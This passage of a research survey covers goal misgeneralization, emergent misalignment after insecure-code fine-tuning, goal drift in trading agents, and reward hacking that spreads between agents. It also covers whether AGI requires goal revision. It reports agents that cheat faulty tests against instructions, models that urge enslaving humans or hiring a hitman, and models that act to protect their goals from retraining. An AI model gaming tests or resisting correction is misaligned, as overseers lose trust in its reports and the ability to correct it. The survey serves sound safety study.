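More varied training largely prevents this. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make an agent seek them anywhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if the best behaviour in training fits two goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one elsewhere. The proof does not establish which goal the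 agent will learn.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for patterns in what agents learn. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then offered the agents 276 pairs of objects, including shapes and a colour that no agent had trained on. If an agent's preferences are consistent, each object should have a score that predicts its choices:

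P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

For example, if A scores one point more than B, and B one more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73% of the other pairs. Training did not require this consistency, so it is good evidence that the agents had something like stable preferences.

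Those preferences also reflected the agents' whole training history. A shape or colour from the first stage kept some of its value after the second stage had rewarded a different object. If both objects were red, the agent came to value red more and learned much less about the new object's shape. Reversing the order of the two stages could change the final preferences considerably.

These agents usually responded more to shape than to colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. Which feature an agent pursues evidently depends on details of the set-up.

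*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a version of CoinRun for language models. The model was trained on multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always A. It learned to favour that position over the correct answer, even on kinds of questions it had not trained on. This is weaker evidence of a wrong goal than CoinRun, because always picking A takes no skill and a fixed rule explains it as well as a goal does.

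None of these agents changed its own goal. The CoinRun agent's weights were the same before and after the coin moved, and the new levels only revealed the goal it already had. Brown and Young's agents acquired new preferences in the second stage, but only because the researchers started rewarding a different object.

### Insecure code and broader misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task can change its behavior well beyond that task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to claim that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman.

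The fine-tuned GPT-4o answered eight selected questions unrelated to programming, and 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers intended. The original model gave no misaligned answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, but only 6% for GPT-4o on a broader set of 48 questions. Betley and colleagues call the effect *emergent misalignment*.

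In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The effect therefore seems to depend on the apparent intention behind the answers. The model still refused most openly harmful requests, so it had not simply stopped refusing.

This probably doesn't count as a new goal. "Go right" explains nearly everything the CoinRun agent did, but no single aim explains both praising Nazi ideology and telling a bored user to take expired medicine. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", and distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation. The model's tendencies changed, but nobody has identified a new goal that it was pursuing.

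Later work measured those tendencies more carefully. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. If a model misbehaves at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, the shift is

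Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, is half of the largest possible increase, so Δ is 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be due to reduced ability. The fine-tuning method left much of Qwen's unusual architecture untouched, which may explain why it barely shifted.

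Domingues and colleagues also found that models with the same misalignment score can behave differently. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of behaviour. Fine-tuning on the insecure-code dataset made the eight models more discriminatory, even though their average score on those questions was zero.

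Researchers disagree about the cause. One account is that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and narrow fine-tuning brings out a bad one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a pattern in a model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised them to as much as 45.4%. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar patterns to web pages about villains and domination.

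Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that a fine-tuned model switches to an evil character. They measured how close each test prompt was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The closer the prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation between distance and evil of −0.73. A model told to play an evil character showed no such trend. Changing only the format of the training data, for instance turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half on average. When the researchers took a misalignment pattern from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model got worse.

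The two accounts are partly compatible. Fine-tuning could strengthen villainous features that already exist in the model, mostly on prompts that resemble the new data. Vetter and colleagues' results fit this, since training on the web pages about villains did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers based on the same content did. Li and colleagues' results are mainly evidence against the stronger claim that one shared character causes every case of misalignment.

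The effect can also be beneficial. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a model with no safety training and trained it to handle two kinds of harmful request, harassment and illegal activity. The model then also behaved better in other safety categories.

In all these experiments, people chose the training data, and the model did not initiate either the narrow change or the broad one. Developers cannot always tell whether they have reversed the broad change. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that after further training on harmless data, a model can pass general tests but still be misaligned on prompts that resemble the original training examples.

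### Drifting from an instruction

A language model agent usually gets its goal from an instruction at the start of its input, and it may stop following that instruction as the input grows. This is called goal drift, and it can happen without any change to the model's weights. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway et al., 2025) measured goal drift in a simulated investment firm. The agent's instructions were either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news stories and emails from colleagues that pushed it towards the other goal, but no instruction to switch.

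The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal without pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. If pressure lowers the share from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Four models from 2024, given a plain statement of the goal, scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when told to maximize profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to minimize emissions. Adding that this was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift.

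In a harder test, the agent was instructed to pursue profits for a while, as a step towards cutting emissions later, and then return to its real goal without a reminder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks afterwards in all 240 runs. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. The agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

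Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with equally long filler, so length alone did not cause it. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with nonsense, drift rose with the amount of nonsense. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past actions, much as they learn a task from examples in a prompt. However, most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

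Newer models resist direct pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal almost perfectly for 30 rounds. But when a newer model took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, it often continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the tests.

Some of this may not be a change of goal. Several models correctly identified their goal after taking over and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the stocks that the earlier agent had bought. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget, but it could equally be that the models kept the goal and failed to carry it out. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) similarly separates runs where the goal is no longer in the model's input from runs where it is still there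 but the model no longer connects it to the right object. An agent can fail in either way without adopting another goal.

Drift can also be hard to tell from sensible adaptation, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers have no agreed criterion for separating the two. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) shows why they need one. Its agents spent hours building browser games, making around a thousand model calls. On large projects, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's work that followed its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run. However, all of its work still served the task, and most of the departures were for features approved after it wrote the plan. A test that compared the agent's actions only with its first plan would have wrongly recorded drift.

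### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's input may also include other agents' work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that tested whether they pick up cheating from one another. Each agent got a programming problem with several tests, one of which was faulty and would reject correct code. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

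Working alone, 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One example was usually enough:

| Model | No accepted cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
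| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% is much higher than its 7% when working alone, probably because the team instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 single agents with an empty record cheated when they read that sentence. Only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it.

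Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted cheater was enough to start it. Over four rounds, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the final share to 12%.

Vaid considers two explanations. The accepted label may act as permission, or the cheat may show agents how to pass a test they had failed. The labels clearly mattered, since telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But 68% is still high, and 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected. Permission can't easily explain those cases, so agents probably learned a method as well.

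Neither explanation requires a new goal. An agent that takes the label as permission has changed its view of what the rules allow, and one that copies the method may have wanted to pass the tests from the start. If exposure had given agents a lasting preference for cheating, they should have kept cheating on other work. The evidence is mixed. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Most of the effect therefore seems to depend on what is in the agent's input, and clearing the input largely removes it.

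Susceptibility also varied with training. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Vaid warns against ranking developers on this basis, because another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Whether any model has revised its goal on purpose

To revise its goal deliberately, an agent would have to consider its current goal, find a reason to prefer another, and act on the new one from then on. None of the experiments on drift or cheating found an agent doing this.

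Arike and colleagues asked the agents in their study what their goal was at the end of each run in the hardest setting. GPT-4o mini, which had drifted most, named a wrong or mixed goal in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong one. The drifting agents thus described themselves as having the goal they were acting on. But they answered with a long record of their own trades in front of them, and could have inferred the goal from that record without ever having chosen it.

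Menon and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which an agent should change its goal but might fail to. After the agent had spent 15 rounds maximizing profits, they rewrote its original instructions to tell it to minimize emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profits. The researchers could not tell whether these models had missed the new instruction or deliberately ignored it. The first explanation seems more likely, because the reasoning version of Sonnet usually did switch, and additional reasoning should not eliminate deliberate resistance.

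There is better evidence of models trying to keep a goal. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes some experiments in which models acted to preserve values from earlier training when they learned that further training might change those values. This is roughly what the finality argument predicts.

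## Goal change and transfer as tests of general intelligence

Language models can now take on many tasks they have never seen, but no experiment has shown one deliberately replacing its final goal. Whether this counts against calling them general depends on the definition of general intelligence. Five well-known definitions all include handling new tasks to some degree, but none requires a system to choose or revise its final goals.

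### Reward from the environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game, puzzle or problem that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count more.

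Suppose a specialist earns the maximum reward of 1 in an environment that takes 20 bits to describe, and nothing anywhere else. Its score is 1/2²⁰, or about 0.000001. A crude learner that earns only 0.1 in a single 10-bit environment scores 0.1/2¹⁰, or about 0.0001, which is about a hundred times as much. By similar reasoning, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. They remark that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until people intervened. Yampolskiy proposed a similar test six years later.

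In "Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence", Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into the agent but rejected this because it would limit each agent to one goal. Telling the agent its goal in words would demand too much language ability from the agent. They settled on a reward signal. The agent's goal is always to get as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it.

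In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. A player who understood this but preferred the thrill of betting on two heads would win only a quarter of the time. The formula gives no credit for choosing a goal, so it would give her a lower score, just as if she had misunderstood the odds.

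Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment.

### Skill for a given amount of knowledge and practice

François Chollet's objection to measuring skill is that developers can buy as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, measures how efficiently a system acquires skill. The full formula averages over many tasks and possible courses of training, but the contribution of one task is roughly

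skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Chollet expresses both as fractions of the information in the shortest adequate solution. Generalization difficulty is the fraction of that solution which a system would still lack if it had only its starting knowledge and the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly. With some invented numbers, three programs that end up equally skilled might compare like this:

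| Program | Skill | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 |
| Slow learner | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.6/3.0 = 0.2 |
| Mostly written in advance | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 |

Experience can exceed 1 because a slow learner may need the same information many times, and each repetition counts as long as the learner still needs it. The third program needs very little practice, but only because its makers had already done most of the work.

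Chollet also separates an intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces. AlphaZero's training algorithm, for example, is an intelligent system, and the frozen network it produces for one game is a skill program, which has skill but no intelligence. Language models blur this distinction because a released model is the frozen product of training but can still acquire new skills from its input.

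For this measure, Chollet assumes that the system is trying to become skilled and does not model why. Each task comes with its own scoring rule, and the evaluator decides how much each task is worth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), therefore describes Chollet's as indifferent to autonomous goal-setting.

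### Levels, profiles and adaptation

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grading scheme instead of a formula in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). It rates performance from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, up to better than any human. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult. The scheme also classes systems as narrow or general, and a general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The team rated Watson as competent but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only emerging. Their table, partly reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), puts Deep Blue in the top 1% for performance but classes it as narrow.

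Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality. They grade autonomy separately and discuss it as a matter of how people deploy a system. A model that only followed instructions could therefore reach the highest level on their two main scales.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence, each worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. The items most relevant to Yampolskiy's test are long-term memory storage, worth 10 points, and adaptation, worth one. Adaptation means inferring an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback on whether each attempt was right. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on both items.

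The score of zero for adaptation is almost certainly out of date, since the best models of 2026 can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Memory is harder to judge, because the agents on MIT's simulated island retained useful lessons for 30 hours but kept them in files. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a strength in one area hides a weakness in another, such as when long inputs and external search make up for missing memory.

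The equal weights are open to question because a system that can't retain anything new from one session to the next would lose only 10 points. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether such a system could be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that a system scoring 90 with no long-term storage would have a form of amnesia.

One remedy is to use an average that falls sharply when any score is very low. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives GPT-5's scores on four parts of working memory as 100, 0, 25 and 50 out of 100. Their ordinary average is 43.8, but their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is only 1.9. It would be zero, but the calculation apparently replaces zeros with a tiny number. If all ten abilities were averaged this way, a complete inability to store new information would sharply lower the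 total.

The ten abilities include planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads to a specified goal, but not choosing goals. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "self-sustaining AI", for a system that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and they think it could arrive before or after AGI.

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* as the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system must have limited computing power, face time pressure and be open to tasks of any content. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) takes this openness to mean that nobody should specify the content of the tasks before developing the system. Deep Blue fails that condition as clearly as it fails Yampolskiy's.

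Wang considers a fixed ability, however impressive, the opposite of intelligence. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, his online book, calls a system "instinctive" if it always gives the same solution to the same problem. A released language model looks instinctive if we count only its weights as the system, but adaptive if we also include its notes. Wang also criticizes Legg and Hutter for ignoring limits on computation. The ideal agent in their theory considers every possibility and picks the best, which people don't usually regard as an intelligent way to solve a problem.

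Wang's program, NARS, revises its beliefs as evidence arrives. People give it tasks, and it derives others by reasoning. Wang's definition of intelligence requires a system's behaviour to change with experience, but does not require its ultimate goals to change.

### Eight systems and two readings

The table applies Yampolskiy's criterion to eight systems. On the strict reading, a system must take up a new task without retraining. The loose reading allows retraining but not new code.

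| System | Strict reading | Loose reading | Infers a goal | Sets itself a task | Revises a final goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Fails | Fails | No | No | No |
| Watson | Similar questions only, less accurately | Similar questions; medicine also needed new software | No | No | No |
| AlphaZero | Fails | Nearly passes for similar board games, which need some new code | No | No | No |
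| CadiaPlayer | Passes for games in its description language | Same | No, the description states it | No | No |
| AdA | Passes for new tasks in its simulated rooms | Same | No, it receives the goal | Only experiments | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Passes for programming problems | Same | No | Chooses its own improvements | No, it cannot edit its score |
| Claude Opus 4.7 on the island | Passes | Passes | Not tested | Yes | No sign of it |
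| GPT-6 Astra in unfamiliar games | Passes | Passes | Yes, after an instruction to win | Only subgoals | No sign of it |

The strict reading works better than the loose one because it clearly separates the two language models from Deep Blue and AlphaZero. But CadiaPlayer and AdA also pass the strict reading if each game or room counts as a domain, and hardly anyone would call either of them general. Passing is therefore little evidence of generality until someone specifies how different the tasks were.

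Even the language models might fail Yampolskiy's own examples, which were mostly physical jobs. Morris and colleagues do not require physical skills for generality, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave them out. If physical work counts, GPT-6 Astra needs a body before it can sort letters. Fitting one sounds like redesign, but if a model could operate a borrowed robot through standard controls without retraining, the robot would be a tool, more like a van lent to a delivery driver than a new set of chess chips.

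### Objections to the criterion

People also need a lot of training, much of it done by other people. If years of medical school don't count as redesign, it seems unfair to count a few hours of fine-tuning. Chollet's measure suggests it would be fairer to count all the relevant information received against people and machines alike. It doesn't matter much whether a language model's pretraining counts as experience or as prior knowledge, because the measure includes both in its denominator.

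People would also have to declare a good deal of prior knowledge and experience. Chollet draws on a theory from developmental psychology that humans are born with some understanding of objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and basic geometry. An adult who learns to cook in a month also relies on decades of other experience. Human learning is therefore poor evidence that anything can learn quickly from nothing. A more useful comparison is how much further experience each learner needs for one more task. In small unfamiliar games, the best models now need less than people do.

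Another objection is that generality comes in degrees, while Yampolskiy's criterion is pass-or-fail. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade the generality of AI agents in levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they proposed five levels, based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered, because they objected to Morris and colleagues' two-way split. Chollet also regards general intelligence as a spectrum, and people are not at the far end of it. They navigate well in two dimensions, much less well in three, and hardly at all in four.

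Yudkowsky takes a similar view in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*, a podcast conversation with the neuroscientist Sam Harris published by Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He calls learning the key to generality and says that generality is in theory a spectrum, though there seems to be a sharp jump between chimpanzees and humans. He considers AlphaZero a step along that spectrum because the same architecture learned both Go and chess.

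The criterion still works despite this objection if it measures how much work people must do for each switch. Deep Blue would have needed a great deal of work, AlphaZero needed less, and Astra needs none to switch between unfamiliar games.

A more serious problem is that a system can switch easily between tasks within a family and fail just outside it. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached a very high level at *StarCraft II*, a war game in which players choose one of three races and fight on many different maps. Sublime points out that it could at first play only one race and only on maps it knew, although even weak human players have no trouble with a new map. A tester who used only familiar maps would have missed AlphaStar's trouble with new ones.

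Chollet's answer is to test systems on tasks that neither they nor their developers have seen. This helps, but the tasks may still all be of one kind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that a benchmark built on his definition can end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Claude Opus 5's much smaller improvement on Witness, a separate set of puzzle games, suggests that this is a real risk. No finite set of tests can rule it out, because the system may still fail on a kind of task that was not tested. People also fail at some tasks, such as four-dimensional navigation, so it makes sense to specify the range of tasks over which a system is general. Chollet recommends the range that humans can learn, on the grounds that it is the only one we know how to assess.

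It can also be unclear whether an ability belongs to the model or to its harness. When Astra played with the ability to run its own code, ARC Prize credited the result to the model and its tools together, partly because ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter, since they want to know whether the model itself has a memory.

Imagine a woman who can't form new memories but writes everything down and constantly consults her notebook. She might do a new job well, though we would hesitate to say she had learned it. For Yampolskiy's question, the woman and her notebook pass together, as long as nobody has to rewrite the notebook for each job. But someone deciding whether to employ her without the notebook needs to know what she can do alone, just as someone moving a model to a different harness needs to know what the model can do without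 the old one.

### Verdicts on the models that pass

In 2023 the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were AGI because they could discuss and attempt so many different things. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough if the answers are unreliable. Three years later the models are far more reliable and can also learn unfamiliar games, but researchers still disagree about whether they are AGI.

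ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In September 2026, it called Astra's results a step change in what frontier models can do, but not AGI. When the foundation launched the games, it had said that even a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. It sees the series of tests as a way to find whatever gap remains between AI and people.

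This is a reasonable policy for a group that designs tests, but it makes claims of AGI very hard to confirm. Whenever a model passes a test, the foundation designs a harder one, and it will stop only when nobody can think of another task that people learn more efficiently than AI does. It is now considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Most people could not improve their own brains or produce a major invention on request, so a model might fail such tests and still learn as broadly as a typical person.

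*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) calls AGI an overloaded term and notes that some researchers doubt it names a coherent concept. It identifies the lack of a measurable definition as a critical bottleneck for progress. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a successor to the Google DeepMind levels, tries to supply one by listing the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

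Sublime's earlier objection, from 2024, was that neural networks were a poor basis for AGI. Some of the evidence, such as AlphaStar's trouble with new maps, is weak now that networks can learn new games in a single session. Sublime also required an AGI to remember past problems so that it does not repeat its mistakes, and current models still depend on their harnesses for much of this memory.

### Must a general agent be able to revise its goals?

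*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes intelligence, which concerns what systems can do, from alignment, which also concerns what they must not do. If this distinction is right, an agent's final goal has no bearing on how general it is. The finality argument supports this view. If it holds, an agent could learn every job that people do, take up each one as a subgoal, and never find a reason to change its final goal. Even an agent that could do all of these jobs would then fail a test that required goal revision, because it kept the same final goal. Harris makes a similar assumption in his conversation with Yudkowsky, when he says that a system built to make paperclips would not spontaneously decide to do something more enlightened, however competent it became.

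A change of goal is also poor evidence of generality. Deep Blue would have been just as narrow if engineers had made it try to lose at chess instead of win. Fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o behave much worse, but did not widen the range of tasks it could do.

If Totschnig is right, however, an agent that cannot question its goal and act on the answer lacks something that a thoughtful adult has. On this view, the usual tests are inadequate because they measure how well a system pursues goals it cannot question.

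*A Matter of Time* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from biology. It objects that a system can gain skill on a fixed benchmark without constructing its own tasks, keeping itself alive or revising the way it measures and controls what it does. It proposes to extend Chollet's measure as follows:

V̄ × ΔK / (C_data + C_energy + C_dev + C_time)

ΔK is the skill gained, the C terms are the data, energy, development and time used, and V̄ is how well the system maintains the conditions for its own existence. A machine that gains 100 units of skill with C terms totaling 10 scores 10 if V̄ is 1, and zero if V̄ is 0. This may be a good measure of how much a system resembles a living thing, but it gives odd results as a measure of generality, because a patient on a ventilator can't keep herself alive but may be able to learn anything.

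The finality argument and Totschnig's objection partly address different questions. The first is about whether a rational agent would change its goal, and the second is about whether a general agent could. Someone who remains a nurse all her life may have been able to change careers. Similarly, the fact that an agent has never changed its goal doesn't show whether it was unable to or simply had no reason to.

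The informative cases are those where an agent would gain by changing its final goal, like Häggström's captured clip-maker. An agent that couldn't do this would do worse by its own standard, so even a defender of the finality argument should count the inability as a limitation. But people have the same limitation. Most parents could not stop loving their children for any sum of money, and nobody thinks them less intelligent for it. Human-level generality therefore can't require the ability to replace a final goal at will.

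General intelligence probably does require the ability to *reinterpret* a goal. If an agent's picture of the world changed, as in de Blanc's examples, and it could not work out what its goal should now mean, it would have nothing to aim for. Totschnig's argument is strong here, since even an agent determined to keep its goal forever would need this ability. Researchers could test for it in existing models by giving an agent an instruction, letting it discover that a key term rests on a mistake, and checking whether it finds a sensible new reading, carries on regardless or stops.
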